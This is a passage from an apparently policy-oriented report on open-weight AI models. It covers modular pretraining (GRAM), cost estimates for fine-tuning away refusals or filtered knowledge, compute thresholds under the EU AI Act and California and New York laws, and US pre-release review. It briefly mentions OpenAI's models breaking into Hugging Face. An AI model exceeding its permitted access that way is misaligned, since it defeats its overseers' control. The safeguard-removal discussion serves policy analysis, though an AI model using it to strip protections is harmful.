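Filtering takes knowledge away from everyone, including people who develop vaccines. A developer could train one model with the sensitive data and another without it, but would have to pay for two training runs. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called GRAM for getting both versions from a single run. Most of the researchers work at the company AE Studio, and they developed GRAM with Anthropic.

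GRAM adds a few small modules to each layer of the model, one for each sensitive subject. The output of the enlarged part of a layer is a sum:

output = E₁(x) + m₂E₂(x) + m₃E₃(x) + …

Here x is the input and E₁ is the shared part, which is always on. E₂, E₃ and so on are the modules, and each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on a virology paper, it makes predictions using both the shared part and the virology module, but the training updates mainly change the module. In the main experiment, about half of these updates left the shared weights unchanged. Most knowledge of virology therefore ends up in what Anthropic calls a removable compartment.

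For an open release, the developer would delete the virology module from the weights file, because anyone with the weights could switch a disabled module back on. The developer could still offer the complete model to a vetted laboratory through a hosted service.

To measure what each version knows, Roland and colleagues compare it with an ordinary model trained on all the data:

compute ratio = (training the ordinary model needed to predict the text equally well) / (all of the ordinary model's training)

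A ratio of 0.6 on virology means the version predicts virology papers as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through its training. Ideally, the ratio would be at least 1 for subjects the developer wants to keep and 0 for those it wants to remove. But the ratio never gets near 0, because a model that has learned English can predict many of the words in any English text.

The first test used a tiny model with 26 million parameters and children's stories on 48 topics, four of which had their own modules. GRAM scored 0.95 on the topics it kept and 0.94 on the general stories, while separate models trained on filtered data scored 0.96 on both. The score on one removed topic fell to 0.61 with GRAM and 0.65 with filtering.

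In a more realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained a model with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. GRAM again performed nearly as well as filtering, and it did nearly as well on general text as the ordinary model. Producing the same five versions by filtering took five training runs. Roland and colleagues then repeated the comparison at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The larger the model, the further it fell behind an ordinary model of the same size on the removed subject. However, they note in a shorter account of the work that larger models were still better at the removed subject than smaller ones.

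GRAM also works better than filtering when data is poorly labelled. When the researchers hid the labels on half the data, the ratio for removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering. A filter lets an unlabelled virology paper into the general data, whereas with GRAM much of what the model learns from it still goes into the virology module. This could be a real advantage, because nobody can label trillions of tokens perfectly.

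The evidence that the removal lasts is much weaker than the evidence for filtering. Roland and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge with only about half a million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used, and they expect that training on more would partly restore it. They measured how well the models predict text, not whether the models can carry out dangerous tasks. They also don't know how well the separation would survive training the model to follow instructions, which every chatbot developer does. Anthropic has not used GRAM in its own products.

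A simpler method, which trains one model on filtered data and then adds a small set of extra weights for each sensitive subject, did about as well as GRAM in the main tests. GRAM did better when several subjects were switched on at once, but a developer who only wants a safe public version doesn't need that, and ordinary filtering may be enough. Modules make more sense for a company that publishes weights and also sells hosted access, although anyone who stole the complete model would get everything the public version lacks.

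In its July statement, Anthropic mentions modular training as a potentially promising way to make open models safer.

### The cost of undoing a safeguard

Somebody with enough resources can undo all of these safeguards, so it is more informative to say how much computing power, data and skill an adversary would need than to call a model "tamper-resistant".

Computing power is the weakest barrier. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, O'Brien and colleagues' attack took:

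6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (3.05 × 10^8) ≈ 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP

That is about 1/1,800 of what it took to train the model. It used two chips for 17 hours, which would cost about $140 at an assumed price of $4 per chip-hour. Training a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B on the same number of tokens would take about 515 chip-hours at the speed Meta achieved, or roughly $2,100. A larger model might need more or less data, so this estimate is rough. Even if a safeguard took ten times as much training to undo, the cost would be only about $1,400 for the smaller model and $21,000 for the larger one. A rule aimed at large training runs would not cover jobs of this size.

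Data is a better barrier. The research dataset used in the attack and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues think an adversary might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find experts to help. Material on real weapons should be even harder to assemble, because that requires someone who already understands the subject. O'Brien and colleagues add that nobody knows how the effort of building such a dataset relates to the harm it makes possible. Casper and colleagues are also unsure that data will be much of an obstacle.

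Running the fine-tuning takes little skill, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that an adversary who can manage 100 steps can almost certainly manage thousands. Choosing the right training material and recognising whether the model's answers are correct take much more skill. A filtered model is therefore most likely to stop beginners who don't know what it is missing. This is useful because beginners are also the people a capable model would help most.

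But only one person has to do this work. An expert who restores the missing knowledge can publish the altered model, and a beginner can then download it for free. Models altered to refuse less have already been downloaded millions of times. A developer should therefore estimate how hard the safeguard would be to undo for the most capable person who might share the result, rather than for the typical user. Fewer people may be willing to share a model that can provide information about biological weapons than one that only refuses less, and hosting sites would have stronger reasons to delete it, but one determined person may be enough to make it available.

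### Safeguards as grounds for release

A government could allow a developer to publish an otherwise dangerous model if its safeguards are good enough. Such a rule should specify the adversary and budget the safeguards must withstand, because "resists fine-tuning" could mean resisting fine-tuning on half a million tokens or on 300 million. A safeguard that costs $10,000 to undo may stop a teenager, but it would not stop the attackers OpenAI had in mind for gpt-oss, who could spend millions of dollars on computing.

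Outsiders should do the testing, because defences have often failed once people other than the developer attacked them. They should be free to combine methods, since O'Brien and colleagues' defences failed against a combination. Such testing is still rare. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release. They also warn that without common tests, developers have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that do well in an evaluation. Exhaustive testing would be too expensive, and researchers don't yet know which attacks are worth trying and which are redundant.

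A test also covers only the attacks known at the time, and after the release somebody may find one that takes fewer resources. The safeguards should therefore pass by a wide margin, wider than a regulator would require for a closed model.

Timing is another difficulty. A developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that a filter has failed, and may then have to start again. A regulator who first examines the filter shortly before release would have to choose between accepting a weak safeguard and asking a company to discard a very expensive model. It would be better for the developer and regulator to agree on the filter before training begins, at least for large training runs.

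Casper and colleagues discuss ways to hold back part of a model while testing continues. A developer could publish most of the layers and run the rest on its own servers, so that nobody could use the model without access to those servers. This slows the model, and researchers have reconstructed small hidden parts. Encryption can keep a model's weights secret while it runs, but so far only for models with tens of millions of parameters. Neither arrangement is an open release in the usual sense, since users can't run the whole model independently.

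The rule could also treat fields differently. The evidence for filtering is strongest for biology, where mistakes may be the hardest to repair, and much weaker for hacking. A developer might reasonably get credit for a well-tested biology filter but not for removing some security data.

Even a very good safeguard protects only the model that has it. Someone who finds K3.1 Pro too weak at hacking can use DeepSeek's model instead, without removing any safeguards. Developers who pay for good filters therefore depend on their competitors to do the same.

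## Training-compute thresholds in law

Developers have mostly decided for themselves whether to build safeguards into open weights. Legal duties apply only to some models, and both European and American lawmakers have used training compute to determine which ones.

A compute threshold places legal duties on any developer whose training run will exceed it, such as notifying a regulator, testing the model or publishing a report. The EU sets thresholds at 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, and California and New York set theirs at 10^26. None of these laws bans open weights. They differ in what a developer must do before publishing a model, and in who is responsible once others modify it.

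### European rules for open models

The EU's AI Act regulates "general-purpose" models, meaning those that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The Act gives no exact test for this, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a rule of thumb. A model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. That is roughly the compute needed to train a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data. A model above the threshold isn't general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, for example, and a versatile model below the threshold may still be general-purpose.

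The developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. A developer based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. These duties begin when the model becomes available on the EU market, and uploading its weights to a public download site counts as making it available. The duties fall on the developer rather than the site, so they apply to a Chinese company that posts a model on Hugging Face.

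Open models can be exempt from both kinds of documentation and from the need for a representative. To qualify, a model must have a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute it. A research-only licence doesn't qualify, nor does one that requires a separate agreement once a product has a certain number of users. The licence may require credit and may prohibit uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety. The developer can sell optional support but can't charge anyone for the model itself, even if academics get it free. The developer must also publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model.

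The Apache 2.0 and MIT licences should pass. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 probably doesn't, because it requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. The commercial restrictions on Alibaba's largest Qwen 3.8 model and the revenue exception in Mistral's licence for Medium 3.5 also look like obstacles.

The Act's exemption spares developers of qualifying open models some paperwork, but they still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, because published weights don't reveal what data the model was trained on.

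### Losing the exemption

An open model loses the exemption if it is classified under the Act as posing systemic risk. The category covers models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP qualifies. The Commission can also add a model trained with less compute if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

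The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can be before training starts. It must then test the model, including with simulated attacks, and assess and reduce the risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties last for the model's whole life. The Commission considers that life to begin with the main training run and to include later development by the same company. On this reading, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is Kimi K3 with further training, would count as the same model as K3.

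An open developer can test a model before release as easily as a closed developer can, but the duties that apply after release are poorly suited to open weights. The developer may learn of a serious incident only from the news, and protecting the weights from theft is pointless once they are public. The Commission can also demand that a developer recall a model in serious cases, but that would only remove the official download page.

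A developer can contest the presumption by showing that its model isn't among the most advanced. The Commission says this standard moves as models improve, so a developer has a better case if its model is eight months behind the frontier than if it is two months behind. The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the argument.

Safeguards do not exempt a model from the category, though a developer that has filtered dangerous biology out of its training data can use the filter to help meet its duty to reduce risk. This seems right for open-weight models, because outsiders have often defeated such safeguards.

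### Who is responsible for a modified model

Thousands of people fine-tune open models, and the Commission didn't want to treat each of them as the developer of a new one. Its general principle is that a modifier takes on a developer's duties only after significantly changing the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The practical test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other.

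Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, shows how high this line is:

(3.8 × 10^25) / 3 ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP

Suppose somebody removes the model's refusals by fine-tuning all 405 billion parameters on 10 million tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, this takes:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × 10^7 ≈ 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP

That is about 1/500,000 of the threshold, so the modifier takes on no new duties. To reach the threshold, the modifier would have to train the model on about 5.2 trillion tokens. Even the most compute-intensive attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran on their filtered models used only about 1/1,800 of the original compute, which is 1/600 of the threshold.

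Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much. A hospital that teaches a model its own terminology may use more compute than someone who removes the model's refusals, so no compute threshold can separate the two. The Commission expects few modifications to meet the threshold at present and describes it as "primarily forward-looking".

The European Commission's general principle could still cover small but dangerous changes, since removing safeguards arguably changes a model's systemic risk. But the Commission says in its public summary of the guidelines that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they use more than one third of the original model's training compute. Anyone who relied on that sentence would have a good defence. The guidelines also aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

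The original developer probably has to consider small modifications instead. The Commission justifies the one-third rule partly by arguing that a developer can't reasonably foresee how larger changes will affect the risk, which implies that it can foresee the effect of smaller ones. On that reading, a developer that publishes a model with systemic risk should first test what fine-tuning with little compute does to it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

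There is also a gap just below 10^25 FLOP. If one company trains an open model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another trains it further with 2 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, enough for the presumption of systemic risk. But the second company used less than a third of the original compute, so by the practical test it isn't the provider, and the first company's own model stayed below the threshold. Apparently neither would have to notify the Commission.

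### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Developers of older models, including Llama 3.1 405B, have until August 2027 to comply. The EU postponed other parts of the Act in July 2026 but not the rules for general-purpose models, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains.

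The Commission's AI Office can now demand information, test models and order changes. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the office prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues".

The European Commission first used its formal powers under the EU AI Act in late August 2026, as technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen confirmed in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One asked developers about safety, security and outside testing. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required training summaries or taken part in informal talks. OpenAI and Anthropic received requests, according to cash.ch's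 *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

Chinese companies also received requests, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), but the Commission has not named them. These requests are not findings that a company broke the law, but they are the closest the Commission is known to have come to acting on open-weight models. The requests for training summaries are relevant to open developers because an open licence doesn't remove the duty to provide them.

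The EU's Joint Research Centre and its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, are also testing Chinese open-weight models. A Commission spokesman called the centre's tests part of a scientific comparison with American and European models (LB.ua, *У Європі дослідники з кібербезпеки тестують китайські моделі штучного інтелекту*, 2026). *EU eyes AI defense as it tests China's open-weight models* (Chang, 2026) connects the testing with EU plans to respond faster to cyberattacks. The tests are research, not enforcement, but they show a practical advantage of open weights for a regulator, because the centre runs the models on its own machines and did not have to negotiate special access with the developers.

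Enforcement of the EU AI Act has critics. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times finding that the AI Office has only about 40 people in its safety unit. The Act also generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it was unclear whether the rules covered the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. A small office will find it especially hard to pursue a foreign company that earns little in Europe and gives its model away.

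### The American laws

The United States first set a compute threshold in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required developers to report to the federal government any training runs above 10^26 operations, their measures for protecting the weights, and the results of their safety tests. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, which partly addressed the objection that specialised models can be dangerous at a much smaller scale. The order also led to a federal study of open weights, which recommended in July 2024 that the government monitor risks but not restrict publication for now. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

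California's legislature went further in 2024 with SB 1047, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls a stricter version of the state's present law. It would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass casualties, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing one. In an earlier version, described in an analysis for the California Assembly, a new Frontier Model Division would have overseen the risk assessments.

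Under SB 1047, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. Below that threshold, the original developer's duty of care would have extended to the modified copies. The compute threshold was close to a third of 10^26, which makes the rule look similar to the EU's, but SB 1047 was much clearer than the EU's guidelines about who was responsible for small changes.

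Many supporters of open weights opposed the bill for this reason. They argued that no developer could vouch for what strangers would do with a published model, so the bill would in practice end large open releases. That was an exaggeration, because the bill required only reasonable care, and developers had to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled. But a developer whose model would be dangerous without its refusals could hardly have met the standard, since refusals are easy to remove. People who fear such releases would consider this the bill's main merit.

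Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

A year later he signed SB 53, which relies on disclosure and has been in force since January 1, 2026. The text, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", who have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. By the day they deploy a new model, they must publish a short report covering its intended uses and any restrictions. Deploying includes letting others copy or modify the model, so publishing weights counts as deployment.

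Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise the results in the report on each model. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Open models are not exempt, but a developer that has written its reports honestly and followed its own plan can publish any weights.

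The law's definition of catastrophic risk also addresses part of the baseline problem. It excludes risks from information that is publicly available in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore cite a textbook, but not a rival's open model, to show that its model's answers add no risk. This prevents developers from using each release to justify the next, at least for risks that come from information.

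SB 53 is less strict than SB 1047 about modified models. It counts the original training run toward a fine-tuned model's compute, but a person appears to become a frontier developer only by personally using more than 10^26 operations. Someone who uses rented chips to remove a model's safeguards has no duties under the law, and the original developer is not required to take reasonable care over the altered copy.

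New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it close to California's law, with the same 10^26 and $500 million thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Large developers must also register with a new state office and help fund it. The law does not cover companies that only use or host somebody else's model.

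The table compares how the state laws and the AI Act treat open models.

| Law | Threshold | Duties for open models | Small modifications | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^23 FLOP, with more duties above 10^25 | Less paperwork, but only without systemic risk | Modifier has no duties below one third of the original compute | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| SB 1047 (California) | 10^26 operations and $100 million | Same as for closed models | Original developer's duty of care continues | Vetoed in 2024 |
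| SB 53 (California) | 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Same as for closed models | No duties for the modifier | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Same as SB 53 | Same as for closed models | No duties for the modifier | In force from January 2027 |

A strong open model can easily fall below 10^26. Llama 3.1 405B used less than half that amount, so none of the state laws would cover it. A mixture-of-experts model with 100 billion active parameters would need about 167 trillion tokens to reach 10^26, more than ten times what Meta used for Llama. The same model would pass the EU's 10^25 threshold at about 17 trillion tokens. Reinforcement learning adds to the total, but some of the best open models may still be outside the American rules.

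The state laws may not last in their present form. A 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and Davis Wright Tremaine considers New York's and California's likely targets. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, also uses the 10^26 threshold. As introduced, it would have stopped states from imposing their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that one of the bill's sponsors proposed in November to let stricter state laws stand. The federal government's review of models before release is voluntary and separate from these laws.

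### Capabilities that fall below the line

All these thresholds are fixed numbers, while the compute needed for any given capability keeps falling. If better methods cut it by a factor of three each year, which is close to published estimates for language models, then after t years a capability that first took C₀ operations takes:

C(t) = C₀ / 3^t

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP takes 10^24 after about 2.1 years (log 10 / log 3). The table applies that rate to a capability that first appeared in a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

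| Years later | Compute needed | Above the American line (10^26)? | Above the EU line (10^25)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 6.7 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 2.2 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 7.4 × 10^24 | No | No |

The training compute needed to reach the capability falls below the American threshold in less than eight months and below the EU's in about two years and nine months. Once it has fallen below a threshold, a developer could publish a new model with the same capability without triggering that threshold's duties, unless, in the EU, the Commission designated the model individually.

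DeepSeek-V3 came out five months after Llama 3.1 405B, took less than a tenth of the compute, and did better on most of the tests that DeepSeek reported. The AI Act's compute threshold creates a presumption of systemic risk for Llama but not for DeepSeek-V3. An official quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons cited DeepSeek's success as a reason to adjust the threshold and add tests of capability.

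Much of the pressure on the EU's threshold has been to raise it. Many ordinary models have passed it as training budgets have grown. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably cross 10^25 within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, and a way for developers to rebut the presumption.

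Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. A regulator that wants to monitor only the most advanced models has to keep raising it, because the largest training runs keep growing. To catch every model with a particular dangerous ability, the regulator would instead have to lower it by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would reach 10^23 in a little over four years and would then cover every model the Commission now considers general-purpose.

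Open weights make it harder to choose a compute threshold. A government can learn which dangers are coming by monitoring frontier models, but the model that makes a dangerous ability available to everyone may be a cheaper open-weight one released a year later.

### Distillation and longer reasoning

Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, gives a developer more capability from each operation, and the European rules exclude most of the stronger model's compute. The Commission counts the compute used to generate private training data, including answers the developer discards, but not the compute used to train the stronger model.

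Suppose a company trains a model with 30 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. It also trains the model on another 100 billion tokens generated by Llama 3.1 405B. Generating them takes about 8 × 10^22 FLOP, so the total is only 2.8 × 10^24. If the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to train Llama also counted, the total would be about four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

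It is sensible to leave out the original model's compute, because otherwise a small company that trained a classifier on a few thousand answers from a large model might seem to have built a giant one. Before its amendment, New York's RAISE Act also covered smaller models distilled from frontier models if their own compute cost more than $5 million, as Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* outlines. The final version follows California's definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, so that provision is gone. It was a reasonable attempt to close a real gap, although a regulator might have struggled to prove which model a foreign developer had distilled.

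Training compute also doesn't measure the gains from letting a model reason for longer before it answers. In AISI's hacking tests, each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. For a model with 37 billion active parameters, that many tokens would take about 7 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a millionth of the EU's threshold. Teaching a model to reason this way counts as training, but the user of an open model decides how long it runs, and may later find ways to get much more out of it than the developer did in its tests.

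### Counting the operations

Any threshold, however well chosen, depends on developers counting their own compute honestly and accurately. The Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, may have used 1.17 × 10^25. This margin hardly matters for most models, but it gives a developer near the threshold a reason to choose a lower estimate.

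The rules also differ on which compute counts. The Commission excludes compute used for failed experiments, for tests and for generating synthetic data that anyone can download. California's law counts the original training run and later training, but its text doesn't mention compute used to generate synthetic data. As developers use more synthetic data, the same model's total could differ noticeably between the two rules.

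Publishing weights makes part of the training-compute count easier to check. Outsiders can see how many parameters an open model has and how many it uses for each token. They still have to trust the developer about the number of training tokens and about any reinforcement learning.

### The case for a rough filter

Hooker sees problems like these as reasons not to rely on compute at all. The relationship between compute and capability has changed repeatedly, and she points to small models that beat much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed the older Falcon 180B with about a fifth of the training compute. She also says governments have never properly explained why danger should begin at 10^25 or 10^26 operations. If they do use compute, she would prefer a threshold that is updated as the field changes and forms part of a broader index of risk.

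Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude guide to risk, but they argue that it has advantages besides allowing an early estimate. Regulators can partly check it from outside, and developers can hardly reduce it without losing some performance. It also tracks cost, so the duties fall on companies that can afford them. At the speed Meta achieved and $4 per chip-hour, a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $28 million and one of 10^26 FLOP about $280 million, so a university laboratory can usually tell at once that the heavier duties don't apply to it.

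California's legislature seems to have wanted the same qualities. SB 53 requires a yearly review of its definitions, starting by January 2027. The review must consider whether developers can tell in advance whether the law covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. The legislature also conceded that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need another law.

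Much of the disagreement is about what the threshold is supposed to do. Hooker argues convincingly that a count of operations can't show how dangerous a model is, but Heim and Koessler want to use it only as a first filter. The EU's rules come fairly close to this, since a developer can contest the presumption and the Commission can add models below the threshold. The American state laws have no way to add a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

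But a filter must also let few dangerous models through, and Hooker's examples are evidence against compute thresholds on this point. Because a missed model does more harm when its weights are open, it would make sense to use a lower threshold for examining models whose developers plan to release the weights. The EU does roughly the opposite, since open models below 10^25 FLOP have fewer duties than closed ones. The exemption covers only paperwork, so it probably does little harm, but it rewards open models for their transparency without accounting for the permanence of a release.

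A lower threshold would also burden many harmless projects. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP, or about $3 million by the estimate above, would cover start-ups and public research groups. It might be reasonable to require a short notification and a standard set of tests from them, but the full duties for systemic risk would be excessive and would probably lead some of these groups to stop publishing.

### Alternatives to compute

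A law could apply to models based directly on their capabilities. In a sense the AI Act already does, because compute only creates a presumption about capability. The Commission can add benchmarks, and its Joint Research Centre published six studies on benchmarks, compute and other criteria in October 2025, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025).

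Capability tests would cover DeepSeek-V3 and exclude an inefficiently trained model that can do little harm. However, they can't be run until much of the training is over. They are also expensive, and a developer who wants a low score can get one by testing badly. Requiring everyone who uploads a model to run tests like OpenAI's on gpt-oss would be unreasonable, so a capability-based law still needs a cheap way to decide which models to test.

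Regulators can also count users. The AI Act lets the Commission consider a model's reach, including its number of registered business users. This works for a hosted service, but an open-weight model has no register of users, and its download count is a poor measure of how many people run it.

A law could also apply to developers instead of models. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do this in part, by reserving their heavier duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Another law could drop the compute threshold entirely and cover any company that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on AI research. It could regulate a company's security and internal use of AI as well as its releases, and the company couldn't avoid the law by training a slightly smaller model.

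Revenue is a poor test for open developers, because a company that gives its best model away may earn very little from it. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and published models near the frontier before it had much of a business. Research spending would be a better measure, though still imperfect if distillation lets a small company catch up cheaply. A developer-based rule also does not cover anyone who downloads a model and removes its safeguards.

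## Government review before release

The EU and some American states now require developers of powerful models to test them or publish safety plans, but developers there don't need official permission to publish weights. A government could instead examine a model itself before the weights are released. The United States completed a framework for this in August 2026, but it is voluntary and excludes open-weight models. China requires official checks before a company offers a chatbot to the public, but probably not before it uploads the weights.

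### From a voluntary test to a licence

The mildest kind of review is voluntary testing. A stricter law would require developers to notify the government of a planned release or hand over the model for testing, but wouldn't let officials block the release. Under a licensing scheme, officials could refuse to allow a release. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), an analysis of the legal risks of AI licensing in the United States, points to three regulators whose methods could serve as templates. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies each type of aircraft, the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs in stages, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires measures to prevent accidents.

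Regulators in other industries can correct their mistakes. If a certified aircraft turns out to have a fault, the government can ground every plane of that type, but it couldn't recall an open-weight model it had wrongly approved. Approval in stages would be easier for an AI regulator to adopt. Z.ai let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 before it published the weights, and a regulator could require other developers to do the same.

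Officials can test some foreign models without the developer's help. British and American government testers measured Kimi K3's hacking abilities while it was available only as a hosted model, but neither government could make its developer, Moonshot, delay releasing the weights. Moonshot uploaded them on July 27, a day ahead of schedule, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models*.

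The think tank CNAS (2026) wants the US Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment of every advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of its release. These assessments would warn defenders and help companies decide whether to use a model, but they would come too late to influence its release.

### From monitoring to encouragement

The Biden administration considered restricting open weights and decided to wait. Its 2023 executive order on AI asked for advice, which the telecommunications agency NTIA delivered in July 2024. The agency compared the marginal risks and benefits of publishing weights and concluded that the evidence neither justified restrictions nor ruled them out for the future. It advised the government to collect evidence, judge it against indicators of risk, and restrict access only if the risks became serious enough.

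That position was defensible in 2024, but it depended on deciding what counted as serious enough, and NTIA left those thresholds for later. Since then, Kimi K3 has completed a simulated attack on a company network, and researchers have used GLM-5.3 to write working attacks on Firefox. Without thresholds, it's hard to say whether these results would have been enough for the government to act.

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 moved federal policy from tolerating open models to promoting them. The plan describes them as valuable to start-ups, which can build on them without depending on a closed provider, and to businesses and agencies with sensitive data, which can run them privately. It also describes them as geopolitically valuable because they could become standards around the world. The plan leaves the decision to release a model to its developer and proposes to help developers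 by improving access to computing power. It calls for CAISI to evaluate frontier systems for national security risks, but doesn't make any release depend on the results.

### The August 2026 framework

The government took a more active role after the hacking abilities of new closed models alarmed officials. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the government develops classified tests of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it. The developer and the government choose those partners jointly, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

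The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. It does not distinguish between open and closed models, but the framework that officials showed to selected companies on August 4 does.

Axios's *Scoop* (2026) describes the framework based on accounts from people briefed on it. The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either term. During the review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who uses it. The framework explicitly doesn't restrict open models after their release. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), officials want to see models that are nearly ready to launch, and staff from several parts of the administration will run the reviews.

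The White House has kept the text of its AI model evaluation framework private. Outsiders don't know which companies or foreign governments might become trusted partners, or how officials would respond to a worrying result. Forlini (2026) reports in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only a select group of companies will know the details of the process. Stan (2026) adds in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that these are big companies, and that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview.

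Keeping the hacking tests secret makes sense because a developer who knew them could train a model to do badly on them, but that reasoning doesn't apply to the review procedure. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute made this distinction in comments to Mitchell (2026) for *SCOOP*. Another policy researcher filed a freedom-of-information request for the document.

The exclusion may not be permanent. Mitchell reported that officials told companies at the August meeting they were considering adding open-weight models. But CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10, and no change to the exclusion seems to have become public since.

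The administration next relied on companies to check themselves. On September 29, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a one-page accord with the White House, promising internal controls, audits and outside evaluations. Trump called this "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, at a meeting on December 3, the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by the end of January. Most of these companies also publish open models. If they apply the accord to those models, their open releases will get some outside scrutiny that the August framework doesn't provide, though no official will examine the weights before release.

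### Whether to include open models

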